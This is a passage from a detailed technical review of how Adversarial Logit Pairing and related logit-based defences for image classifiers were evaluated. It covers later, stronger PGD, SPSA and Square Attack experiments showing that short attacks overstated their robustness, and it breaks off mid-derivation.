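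The competition rankings also depended on how accuracy was summarised. Organisers ranked defences by average accuracy over all submitted attacks, on a deliberately easy set of images. The winner averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy scored at least 53.6% against every attack.

Kannan and colleagues measured ALP's 47% against a black-box attacker that never queries the model. Tramèr's team had pointed out that an attacker who can query a model and see its confidence scores could estimate the gradient from small changes in them, but they left such attacks for later work. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) used up to 10,000 queries to reduce the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 73.4% to 1.8% at a perturbation budget of 16/256. That model was not trained with ALP, but the result shows that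 accuracy against transferred attacks may be a poor guide to accuracy against an attacker who can query the model.

Tramèr and colleagues had advised testing every defence with both white-box and black-box attacks to expose gradient masking. The logit methods all did better against the black-box attacks, so they passed this check:

| Model | White-box accuracy | Black-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|
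| Squeezing, MNIST | 86.4% | 96.8% |
| CLP, SVHN | 39.1% | 55.8% |
| ALP, ImageNet | 27.9% | 46.7% to 47.1% |

This is weaker reassurance than it looks, because transferred attacks often fail. Kurakin and colleagues found that when iterative attacks towards the least likely class fooled the network they were made on, they fooled a second network only 9% to 15% of the time. One-step attacks transferred 47% to 59% of the time. A white-box attack can therefore miss many adversarial examples and still do more damage than a transferred one.

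### How far the attacks could move a pixel

The farthest a pixel can travel is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, and the range open to it is twice the budget. Kannan and colleagues' settings give the following distances:

| Data | Steps and step size | Farthest a pixel can travel | Width of the allowed range | Steps from the original value to the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 of 2.55/255 | 102/255 | 153/255 | 30 |
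| SVHN | 10 of 3/255 | 30/255 | 24/255 | 4 |
| ImageNet | at most 10 of 2/255 | 20/255 | 32/255 | 8 |

On SVHN a pixel can cross the whole range with two steps to spare, but on ImageNet it can cover less than two-thirds of the range even if every step goes the same way. If the attack starts each pixel at a random point in the range and the most harmful value for a pixel is at the upper edge, a pixel that starts within 12/255 of the lower edge can't get there in ten steps. This applies to 12/32, or 37.5%, of random starts.

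Starting from the original image avoids this, but the attack can then recover from only a few wrong steps. On ImageNet, if a pixel's first step goes the wrong way, the other nine bring it exactly to the correct edge, but after two wrong steps it falls short by 4/255. The SVHN attack can recover from three wrong steps out of ten, and the MNIST attack from five out of 40.

On MNIST, the distance an attack has to cover is shorter than it looks for most pixels. They are almost black or almost white, and an attacker can't make a black pixel any darker or a white pixel any lighter. The range for such a pixel is only 76.5/255 wide, so 30 steps will cross it.

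For comparison, Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. The steps added up to 40/255, enough for a pixel to cross its allowed range of 16/255 two and a half times. They also tried other settings, and none lowered accuracy much further.

A short attack can still be strong. Kurakin's team used 20 steps of 1/255, which cover the same 20/255 as ten steps of 2/255, and cut the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 to 0.7%. Kannan and colleagues' own attack cut M-PGD's accuracy to 3.9% in at most ten steps. The gradient led quickly to adversarial examples on those models, but the experiment didn't establish whether it did so on an ALP model. The obvious check was to give the attack more steps and see if accuracy kept falling. Engstrom's team later did this with a released ALP model, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

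### What the scores could establish

M-PGD's 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet shows that the model isn't robust, because the attack succeeded on 96% of images. ALP's 27.9% is only an upper bound on its robustness, so the measured gap of 24 points doesn't establish any minimum improvement. Concluding that ALP was better required assuming that ten steps of PGD worked about as well on both models. That was a strong assumption, because ALP's penalty acts on the logits and the attack computes its gradients through them.

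Kannan and colleagues also reported only targeted accuracy on ImageNet. A targeted attack aims at one of the 999 wrong classes for each image. A model might resist an attack aimed at getting a dog labelled "teapot", yet fail at once when the target is a similar breed. Engstrom's team pointed out that reporting only targeted accuracy made the claim weaker.

All of their attacks, including the transferred ones, relied on gradients from some model. They followed advice on targeted attacks from a paper by Athalye and colleagues, who ended it by urging researchers not to rely on methods that only stop attacks based on gradient descent. Athalye and colleagues added that a defence must hold against future attacks as well as existing ones.

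Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that their defences "are not currently certified or verified", and that nobody had proved the true robustness to be close to what they had measured. They also warned that the defences were not yet enough to secure a real system and that someone might develop attacks against them. They proposed training on such attacks, since the pairing penalty works with any method of generating adversarial examples.

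## Longer attacks on the released ImageNet model

In July 2018, Kannan's team released code for ALP and some of their trained models. The same month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an attack on the ImageNet model. Because they had the weights, they could lengthen the attack without changing the defended model.

Engstrom and colleagues first used the released evaluation code, which ran PGD for 20 steps by default, already twice as many as the longest ImageNet attack in the original paper. They increased only the number of steps, to 100, and found that accuracy fell significantly, though they gave no figure for that run. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack, for ease of use, and ran it until it converged (further steps no longer changed the loss much) or reached 1,000 steps.

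The attack otherwise kept to the conditions that Kannan and colleagues had set. The attacker had the weights, could change each pixel by at most 16/255, and had to produce a specific wrong class, which Engstrom's team picked at random for each image. The attack also used the same method, and succeeded by following the ALP model's own gradients for longer. It did not need a smooth approximation, as the attack on thermometer encoding had.

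| Attack at a budget of 16/255 | Attacker's success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, random target class | 98.6% | 0.6% |
| Untargeted | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The two columns in the first row don't add up to 100% because a targeted attack can miss its target and still make the model misclassify the image. Out of 1,000 images, the model assigned about 986 to the attacker's chosen class, 6 to the true class, and the other 8 to some third class. Kannan and colleagues had reported accuracy, so 0.6% is the figure to compare with their claim.

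*Adversarial Logit Pairing* made no claim about untargeted attacks on ImageNet, and Engstrom's team ran one only for completeness. It still gives a tighter upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy than the targeted attack does, at 0.1%.

This evidence is hard to dispute because each successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can test on the public model, and Engstrom et al. also published their attack code. A bug that weakened the attack would have made the measured accuracy too high. Only a bug that let pixels change by more than the allowed amount could have exaggerated the attack's success.

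### Slower convergence, same outcome

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same attacks on an ordinarily trained classifier. They concluded that ALP had not increased robustness, because both networks had roughly 0% accuracy at 16/255. This doesn't rule out a modest gain at smaller perturbations, where the two accuracies could differ.

For a single image, the team plotted the loss after each step of the attack on each network and marked the step at which the attack first succeeded. Both the targeted and untargeted attacks needed more steps on the ALP model, and the team reported that this was generally true for other images too. This may be because the loss surface around the original image was sometimes bumpier and lower on the ALP model, as the team's plots showed.

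A short evaluation makes this delay look like robustness. Suppose an attack fools the ordinary network at step 5 and the ALP network at step 60. An evaluator who stops at step 10 would count only the ALP network as robust, although an attacker can fool both within the same perturbation budget. In the terms Uesato and colleagues had introduced, the released model had high obscurity to a short PGD run and very little to a long one.

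Making attacks take more steps is, alone, a poor way to protect a model. A 1,000-step attack takes a hundred times as much computation as a 10-step attack, but the attacker does that computation only once per picture and can stop as soon as the model gives the wrong answer. The defender can't increase the computation an attack needs much further without also slowing down training, since every adversarial training step has to run its own attack.

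### Objections to the training recipe

Engstrom and colleagues also raised two objections to how the model had been trained, both based on comparing ALP with the worst-case problem of Mądry and colleagues. They trained no models of their own, so the attack shows that the released model fails but doesn't show that either training choice they criticised caused the failure.

One objection was that the clean-only form of ALP computes its classification loss on clean images, whereas Mądry's method uses only altered ones.

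Robustness is still possible with this kind of training. If the logits of the clean and altered images are a Euclidean distance d apart, the gap between any two logits can differ between the images by at most √2·d. The cat with clean logits (4, 1, 0) has a margin of 3, so its altered copy can be misclassified only if d is at least 3/√2, or about 2.12, which gives a pairing penalty of d² = 4.5. If the penalty on this image is lower, the model classifies the altered copy correctly, even if it never trained on that copy's label.

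But the guarantee has two weaknesses. First, the threshold is half the square of the margin, so it shrinks when the model shrinks its logits. With clean logits of (0.4, 0.1, 0), for example, the penalty has to be below 0.045. Second, the guarantee covers only the altered copy that the training attack found. If that attack is weak, the clean image's logits can match those of the copies used in training and still be far from those of other copies within the budget. A classification loss on altered images has the second weakness too, which is why Mądry's method depends on a strong attack during training.

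The objection is also weaker against the mixed-minibatch recipe that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended, because that recipe trains the model to label the altered copies correctly.

The other objection concerns targeted attacks during training. Mądry's inner problem looks for the perturbation that most raises the loss on the true class y. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues looked instead for the perturbation that most lowers the loss on a chosen wrong class, written y_adv:

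$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad\text{became}\quad \min_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y_{\text{adv}})$$

Targeted and untargeted attacks can pick different perturbations. Suppose that, within the budget, an attacker can change a cat's logits for cat, dog and airplane to either (1.2, 1.9, −1.0) or (1.6, 0.9, 0.8). The first change makes the model predict "dog", with a loss of 1.14 on the true class. With the second, the model still predicts "cat", with a loss of 0.67. An attack aimed at "airplane" would choose the second change, because it raises the probability of airplane to 23% instead of 4%. The model then trains on an altered picture that it already classifies correctly, instead of the one that would have fooled it.

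With 1,000 classes, most targets are very different from the true class, so this may happen often. Resisting such attacks is a weaker requirement than resisting every attack within the budget. The formula that Engstrom's team gave for ALP uses the untargeted inner problem, so it doesn't fully describe the ImageNet recipe they were criticising.

Targeted training may have weakened M-PGD, the baseline that scored 3.9% on ImageNet, as well as ALP, since Kannan and colleagues trained both models against targeted attacks. Mosbach and colleagues later compared targeted and untargeted training on Tiny ImageNet and found that untargeted training produced more robust models when half of the training images were clean.

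### The dispute over which model was attacked

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said that the numbers in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. Engstrom's team reported this reply in their paper and added that the original authors were investigating those models. The 0.6% and the 27.9% therefore describe different networks, as well as different attacks:

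| | Models in the original paper | Model that Engstrom's team attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Inception v3 and ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 |
| Images in the classification loss | Half clean, half adversarial | Clean only |
| Attack steps | At most 10 | Up to 1,000 |
| Accuracy under targeted attack | 27.9% and 30.2% | 0.6% |
| Weights available to outsiders | No | Yes |

The attacked model also used smaller images, with ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, while Inception v3 normally takes pictures of 299 by 299. The smaller pictures have 12,288 colour values each, compared with about 268,000 in the larger ones. Since the budget limits each value separately, an attacker has more to work with on a larger picture. Image size therefore gives little reason to expect that the unreleased Inception v3 was harder to attack, although a network may also learn better features from more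 detailed pictures.

Architecture probably matters less. Kannan and colleagues had measured only 2.3 points between Inception v3 and ResNet-101, admittedly with their own short attack.

The training recipe is a more serious difference, as Mosbach and colleagues pointed out, because Engstrom's team tested only one model, which was clean-only. A model trained to classify adversarial images correctly might well have kept some accuracy under the longer attack. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that ALP "is not robust under the considered threat model", but their experiment supports this only for the clean-only version at one size and architecture.

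They also did not report the released model's accuracy under the default 20-step attack, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 27.9% and 0.6% is due to the attack and how much to the change of model. Results on another released model help to separate the two. Mosbach's team attacked the clean-only ALP model that Kannan's team had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, and its accuracy was 31.8% under a ten-step attack and 3.6% under the strongest attack they ran. The weights were the same in both tests, so the attack accounts for the whole drop. A short attack can therefore produce a score of about 30%, close to those in the original paper, on a model with almost no robustness.

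Engstrom's team mistakenly listed a baseline of 1.5% for Mądry's method, where Kannan and colleagues had 3.9% for M-PGD. This doesn't affect the attack, which did not involve a baseline trained with Mądry's method.

Running a longer attack on the unreleased models would have taken little computation. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and ten-step adversarial training needs at least 11 forward and backward passes for each, or about 14 million per epoch. Attacking 1,000 validation images for 1,000 steps takes one million passes, about 7% as many. Kannan's team had the weights, and the attack code was public. No later statement from the team about those models is known, nor is any stronger attack on those models by anyone else.

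The 27.9% therefore remains an upper bound from a short attack, and no one is known to have confirmed or refuted it on the original weights. Later researchers could test only the models that were available. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) listed ALP on ImageNet as a ResNet-50, which is the architecture of the released model but not of either model in the original paper.

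## Retrained models under parameter searches, restarts and gradient-free attacks

Engstrom and colleagues had attacked one released model, which was trained to classify only clean images. Their result did not show whether CLP and logit squeezing work, or how ALP performs in the form that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended, with adversarial images in half of each minibatch. Later in 2018, Mosbach and colleagues at Saarland University and the University of Tübingen investigated both questions in a paper they revised in 2019. They trained models with each of the three losses on three datasets and attacked them with increasingly strong versions of PGD. The CLP and logit squeezing models lost almost all their accuracy. Some ALP models kept a useful amount, but only a few points more than models adversarially trained without pairing.

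### The models and the attacks

On MNIST the team used LeNet, the same small convolutional network as Kannan and colleagues, and on Tiny ImageNet they used the same ResNet-50 architecture as the released ALP model. On CIFAR-10, which the original paper had not covered, they used a 20-layer ResNet. They trained all these networks from scratch, because fine-tuning a model pretrained on the full ImageNet would have mixed the effect of pairing with that of the extra data. They also tested the fine-tuned Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan's team had released.

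The perturbation budget was 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 budget is twice the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used, which helps explain why even adversarially trained models score below 10% on that dataset. The attacks were untargeted on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and aimed at a random wrong class on Tiny ImageNet. Each accuracy was measured on 1,000 test images.

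Each model faced PGD at three strengths:

| Data | Short attack, one run | Stronger settings, one run | Stronger settings, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 steps of 2.55/255 | 200 steps of 50/255 | 10,000 runs |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 steps of 2/255 | 100 steps of 4/255 | 100 runs |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 steps of 2/255 | 100 or 400 steps of 4/255 | 100 runs |

The short MNIST attack uses the same settings as Kannan and colleagues. For the stronger attack, Mosbach's team searched a grid of step sizes and step counts. They settled on a surprisingly large step size of 50/255, which can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget in two steps, compared with 30 at the usual step size. Large steps can help when the loss has many small peaks, because they can carry the attack past the nearest peak, where an attack with small steps would stop.

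The first version of the paper gives 100 steps on Tiny ImageNet and the revised version gives 400. The accuracies are identical, so the revision probably corrected the description without new runs.

### How far the accuracies fell

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Short attack | Stronger settings, one run | Stronger settings, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
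| MNIST | CLP | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, half clean | 99.1% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLP | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, half clean | 73.8% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CLP | 48.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
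| Tiny ImageNet | Released ALP model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial, half clean | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the ranking of defences depends on the attack settings. Squeezing, which takes a fraction of the computation of adversarial training, beats it by 8.4 points under the short attack but trails it by 5.6 under the strongest. The released ALP model is also 6.7 points ahead of adversarial training under the short attack and 5.8 behind under the strongest.

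Ten steps of PGD reduced CLP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.8%, below the 10% that a model would get by always giving the same answer. So CLP does not dependably improve accuracy even against the weak attack that had made it look good on MNIST and SVHN.

The retrained squeezing model is not a perfect copy of the original. On MNIST it scored 70.6% under the same 40-step attack for which Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4%, probably because the team had to guess the noise level and other settings. The original model may have been better, but the evidence for that is its higher score under an attack that overstated the retrained model's accuracy by at least 65 points.

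The adversarially trained MNIST model also lost accuracy, falling 7.4 points between the short attack and the strongest, to 88.2%. Mądry and colleagues measured a similar 89.3% on their own network with 20 restarts.

### Why thousands of restarts matter

If a single run of PGD succeeds on an image with probability p, the chance that at least one of R independent runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^R$$

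If only one run in 2,000 finds an adversarial example for a particular digit (p = 0.0005), a single run fails 99.95% of the time. The chance that all 10,000 runs fail is 0.9995^10,000, or about 0.007, so the attack succeeds with probability of about 0.993. The next table compares this digit with an easier one, for which one run in 20 succeeds.

| Number of runs | Chance of success if p = 0.0005 | Chance of success if p = 0.05 |
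|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 64% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times on each of several test images against the MNIST model trained with CLP and plotted the final losses. On some images, nearly all runs ended with a loss too low to guarantee a wrong answer, and only a few starting points led to a high one. The networks of Mądry and colleagues had shown no such outliers, so 20 restarts are plenty for them but far too few for the CLP model.

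Restarts caused about half of squeezing's accuracy loss on MNIST. Better settings alone lowered its accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and the remaining 9,999 runs lowered it to 5.0%. On CIFAR-10, better settings lowered accuracy by 20 points and restarts by another 5.3. But the team ran only 100 restarts on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the table shows that 100 runs would miss a digit with p = 0.0005 about 95% of the time. The 1.7% for squeezing and the 3.6% for the released ALP model could well drop further with more runs.

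On MNIST, an attack of 10,000 runs with 200 steps each takes two million gradient steps on an image if every run fails, compared with 40 in the short attack. Evaluating a full test set this way takes a lot of computation.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reported that a squeezing model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stopped falling at nine random restarts. It also reported that an attack with no limit on perturbation size reduced the model's accuracy to zero, and concluded from this that the model did not benefit from obfuscated gradients.

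Neither check is strong. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation can replace the whole picture, so zero accuracy shows only that the gradients eventually lead to a wrong answer, possibly far from the original image. The plateau rules out common weaknesses but not rare ones. If each run has a one in three chance of fooling the model on some image, nine runs find an adversarial example 97% of the time. If the chance is 0.0005, they find one 0.4% of the time, so accuracy would look flat long before the attack had found all the adversarial examples it could.

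The model might still be more robust than the one Mosbach's team attacked. It was trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 30, apparently on the 0–255 pixel scale, which is about twice their noise. Its penalty weight was also much larger (10 against 0.25, if the two papers define the weight in the same way). Only a stronger attack on this model could show whether it is more robust or was just tested with a weaker attack.

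### How much ALP adds to adversarial training

ALP did better than CLP and squeezing in the same tests. The relevant comparison is between models whose training differed only in the pairing penalty. The next table gives accuracy under the strongest attack. "Half clean" means the M-PGD mixture, and "all adversarial" means Mądry's original method. On Tiny ImageNet, the training attacks targeted the class the model rated least likely.

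| Data | Training images | Adversarial training alone | With ALP | Difference in points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half clean | 88.2% | 89.9% | +1.7 | 1.2 |
| MNIST | All adversarial | 88.0% | 85.7% | −2.3 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half clean | 7.3% | 10.5% | +3.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | All adversarial | 6.7% | 6.4% | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half clean | 9.4% | 13.5% | +4.1 | 2.9 |
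| Tiny ImageNet | All adversarial | 16.3% | 16.5% | +0.2 | 0.1 |

The last column allows for the small test set. A percentage measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the percentage as a fraction. With 1,000 images, this is about 0.95 points near 10% or 90%. The difference between two such percentages has a standard error of roughly 1.3 to 1.7 points. As a rule of thumb, a difference under two standard errors is hard to tell from chance.

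By that rule, the gains from half-and-half training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are probably real. The gain on MNIST and the loss at full adversarial training could both be due to chance.

This calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but they were probably measured on the same images, which can make the comparison more precise. A gain of 1.7 points is 17 images. If the two MNIST models disagreed on only 47 images, 32 in favour of ALP and 15 against, the gain would be about 2.5 standard errors. If they disagreed on 195, as two unrelated models would, it would be 1.2. The paper doesn't give image-by-image results, so it is unclear how strong the evidence for the MNIST gain is.

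Results also vary because training is random, and testing on more images doesn't remove this variation. Mosbach and colleagues list one recipe on Tiny ImageNet (clean training plus ALP, with least-likely targets) in two tables with different results. Its accuracy under the short attack is 17.2% in one table and 12.2% in the other. If these are two training runs of the same recipe, randomness in training alone can change accuracy by five percentage points, at least under a weak attack. Under the strongest attack, the two figures are much closer, at 0.8% and 0.3%.

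ALP improves accuracy under attack when half of the training images are clean, but not when all of them are adversarial. A plausible reason is that including clean images weakens the training's effect on robustness, and the pairing penalty restores some of it. Removing the clean images also improves robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, moving from half to all adversarial images without pairing raised accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 16.3%, a larger gain than ALP's 4.1 points, but lowered clean accuracy by five points, compared with one point for ALP.

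Clean training plus ALP, the recipe that Engstrom and colleagues had criticised, gave mixed results. It matched adversarial training on MNIST, with 88.9%, and was the best of all the CIFAR-10 models, with 10.7% against 7.3% for the best adversarial training (a difference of 2.7 standard errors). On Tiny ImageNet, the models trained from scratch with this recipe reached 1.4% or less. The Tiny ImageNet result agrees with the Engstrom team's findings on the larger ImageNet model, but their objection to the recipe doesn't hold on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that testing a single model on a single dataset may not support general statements.

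The text of their paper reports that the clean-only MNIST model improves on adversarial training by 1.7%, but their table shows a gain of 0.7 percentage points, from 88.2% to 88.9%. The 1.7 figure is for the half-and-half model.

The CIFAR-10 gain is probably real, but the models barely work at this budget. A classifier that assigned every image to the same class would have 10% robust accuracy on ten equally common classes, and no attack could lower it. ALP's 10.7% is about the same. The comparison shows that pairing raised measured robust accuracy, but it gives little evidence about whether pairing would help at the more usual budget of 8/255.

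The gain on Tiny ImageNet is far smaller than the 24 points (27.9% against 3.9%) that Kannan and colleagues reported on the full ImageNet. The most comparable models in the new tests, trained on half clean images and against targeted attacks, scored 25.1% without pairing and 26.3% with it under ten steps of PGD. The ALP model therefore scored close to the original figure, while the baseline was more than 20 points better than the original baseline. The datasets differ, and a 200-class problem is easier than a 1,000-class one, but most of the original gap may well have come from an M-PGD baseline that trained badly.

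Under the stronger attack, ALP's lead in that pair grew from 1.2 points to 4.1. The short attack had slightly understated ALP's advantage, so short attacks don't always overstate the newer method's advantage.

### The choice of training target

The appendix of the paper tests the other objection that Engstrom's team had raised, that training against targeted attacks departs from Mądry's worst-case objective. Mosbach and colleagues trained further models on Tiny ImageNet against untargeted attacks. They attacked all of them twice, once aiming at a random wrong class and once at the class that the model rated least likely. These are the accuracies after 100 restarts:

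| Training images | Training attack | ALP | Clean accuracy | Random target | Least-likely target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half clean | Least-likely target | No | 46.3% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Half clean | Least-likely target | Yes | 45.2% | 13.5% | 17.4% |
| Half clean | Untargeted | No | 54.7% | 17.9% | 15.5% |
| Half clean | Untargeted | Yes | 37.4% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| All adversarial | Least-likely target | No | 41.2% | 16.3% | 21.8% |
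| All adversarial | Least-likely target | Yes | 37.0% | 16.5% | 19.7% |
| All adversarial | Untargeted | No | 19.6% | 12.5% | 13.2% |

Switching from targeted to untargeted training raised the half-clean model's accuracy against random targets from 9.4% to 17.9%, a gain of 8.5 points and about twice what ALP added to the same starting model. The switch needs no new loss term, and it also raised clean accuracy from 46.3% to 54.7%.

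Against least-likely targets, the order reverses: ALP added 4.1 points and the switch to untargeted training added 2.2. Each accuracy is an upper bound on the same true value, so the fairest single figure for a model is the lower of its two scores. On that basis, the plain half-clean model has 9.4%, ALP raises it to 13.5%, untargeted training to 15.5%, and the two together to 20.1%. Untargeted training still helps more than ALP, but by two points rather than four.

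The four models trained against least-likely targets all scored 3.2 to 5.5 points higher when the evaluation also used least-likely targets than when it used random ones. Testing them only with least-likely targets would therefore have overstated their robustness. The models trained on untargeted attacks showed no consistent pattern.

When all training images were adversarial, the untargeted model reached only 19.6% clean accuracy and was less accurate under attack than the targeted model. This network seems to have been unable to learn from worst-case images alone at a perturbation budget of 16/255 with 200 classes.

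The most robust combination also lost the most clean accuracy. Adding ALP to the untargeted half-clean model lowered accuracy on clean images from 54.7% to 37.4% and raised accuracy under attack by 2.2 to 6.7 percentage points.

None of these tests used an untargeted attack on Tiny ImageNet, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower than the figures in the table.

### SPSA

All of these attacks follow gradients, and a model that fools one gradient-based attack may partly fool another. The usual cross-check is an attack that only looks at the model's outputs. Uesato and colleagues had introduced one to this field, based on a 1992 optimisation method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It estimates the slope of the loss by trying random directions:

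$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\delta v_i) - L(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i$$

Each v_i is an image-sized array of random +1s and −1s. The attack evaluates the loss at a small distance δ along v_i and at the same distance in the opposite direction, then moves its estimate in every pixel towards the side with the higher loss. Averaging over many directions cancels most of the randomness. The attack then takes a step and projects back into the budget, as PGD does.

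The finite distance δ is used because a bump much narrower than δ hardly affects the result, whereas the exact gradient at a point on the bump's slope is almost entirely determined by the bump. However, with Uesato and colleagues' setting of 8,192 directions, each step takes over 16,000 evaluations of the model.

SPSA is a weak attack when it uses too few directions per step. On an undefended ImageNet network with a perturbation budget of 2/255, it left 29% accuracy with 256 directions, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. An evaluation that used only 256 would therefore have overstated the network's robustness.

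Mosbach and colleagues reduced the MNIST squeezing model's accuracy to 5.0% by using restarts. The short PGD run had left 70.6% accuracy, and a single SPSA run had left 54.1%. Without the restarts, an evaluator could have taken these two results as confirmation by independent methods that the model resists about half of all attempts.

The same kind of agreement was more meaningful in an earlier test. Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255 and measured 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. They took this as evidence, "far from conclusive", that PGD is nearly optimal on that network. The evidence was credible because many restarts had given consistent results on networks trained that way. The squeezing model had no such record, and two weak attacks can easily fail on the same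 images.

### Square Attack

A better gradient-free attack arrived in 2019. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the idea of estimating a slope. Two of them, Maksym Andriushchenko and Matthias Hein, had also worked on the paper with Mosbach. Their attack is a random search:

1. Start from the original image plus vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by the full budget at random in every colour channel.
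2. Pick a square at a random position and set all its pixels to the upper or lower edge of the budget, with one random choice per colour channel.
3. Compute the margin.
4. Keep the change if the margin went down. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat with new squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop as soon as the model gives a wrong answer.

On a 28 by 28 MNIST image, the first squares are 15 pixels wide, because the attack is set in these tests to start by changing 30% of the pixels at a time. By the end of the run, each square is a single pixel. The attack needs only the model's scores for each class, not its weights.

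Bumps in the loss surface affect Square Attack much less than PGD. The attack can move a pixel in the chosen square from one edge of its allowed range to the other, and it only compares the margin before and after, without estimating the slope in between. SPSA does estimate the slope, over a short distance, and Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that attacks based on such finite differences also suffer from gradient masking.

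They ran the attack on the CLP and logit squeezing models that Mosbach's team had published, with one run and at most 20,000 queries per image. They compared it with two other query-based attacks. Bandits estimates the gradient from queries, and SignHunter searches for the signs of the gradient over progressively finer blocks of the image. The two PGD columns repeat the results of the short attack and the strongest attack from Mosbach and colleagues.

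| Model | PGD, short | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| CLP, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

A single run of Square Attack lowered the MNIST squeezing model's accuracy more than 10,000 runs of PGD did. Its 20,000 queries needed 20,000 forward passes through the network, about 200 times fewer than the roughly four million forward and backward passes needed for PGD's two million steps. The saving in computation is small on CIFAR-10, because Mosbach's team used only 100 restarts there.

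The table also strengthens the warning about SPSA. The MNIST squeezing model kept 70.6% accuracy under short PGD, 65.7% under SignHunter and 54.1% under SPSA. PGD uses gradients and the other two don't, but all three overstated the model's accuracy by more than 50 points.

Square Attack also misses some adversarial examples. It left the CIFAR-10 squeezing model with 7.2% accuracy, while PGD with 100 restarts had left it with 1.7%. The lowest accuracies under any attack are 2.6% on MNIST and 1.7% on CIFAR-10 for squeezing, and 4.1% and 0.0% for CLP.

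Square Attack does not break every model, so it can help distinguish robust models from fragile ones. With 50 restarts, it reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network to 88.25%. Many teams had tried to break this network with full access to its weights, and the best white-box result at the time was 88.13%. Single runs of Square Attack were also consistent, with ten runs using different random seeds on 1,000 images giving an average accuracy of 87.0% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Croce and Hein later included the attack in AutoAttack, their standard set of attacks.

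Restarts don't always make PGD reliable, as results on the same network show. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under a different budget, limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 2.0 with no separate limit on each pixel. The network had not trained against such attacks. PGD left 79.6% accuracy after one run, 67.4% after ten and 59.8% after a hundred, while one run of Square Attack left 16.7%. So an adversarially trained model can also mask its gradients outside the budget it trained on, and an evaluator who only added PGD restarts would have seen accuracy fall slowly, with no indication of how low it could go.

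Andriushchenko and colleagues reported no Square Attack results for the ALP models, so the best evidence on those models is how they responded to stronger PGD. On CIFAR-10, with good attack settings, 100 restarts lowered the accuracy of clean training plus ALP from 11.7% to 10.7%. Adversarial training lost about as little, while logit squeezing lost three-quarters of its remaining accuracy. On MNIST, 10,000 restarts lowered the accuracy of the clean-only and half-and-half ALP models by about five points each, the same as for adversarial training alone. The model that combined ALP with all-adversarial training lost eight points, so it finished behind its baseline after leading by 1.4 points under the short attack.

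## What the losses do to logits, gradients and the loss surface

Short PGD runs missed most of the adversarial examples for the CLP and squeezing models. Small logits may be part of the reason, since they can lead gradient-based attacks in unhelpful directions. Squeezing shrinks the logits by design, and Summers and Dinneen worked out from the gradient of the pairing penalty that ALP also shrinks them as a side effect.

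### How pairing shrinks the logits

For one class, write ℓ for the logit of the clean image and ℓ̃ for the logit of its adversarial copy. With the factor of one half that Summers and Dinneen use, the penalty and its two derivatives are

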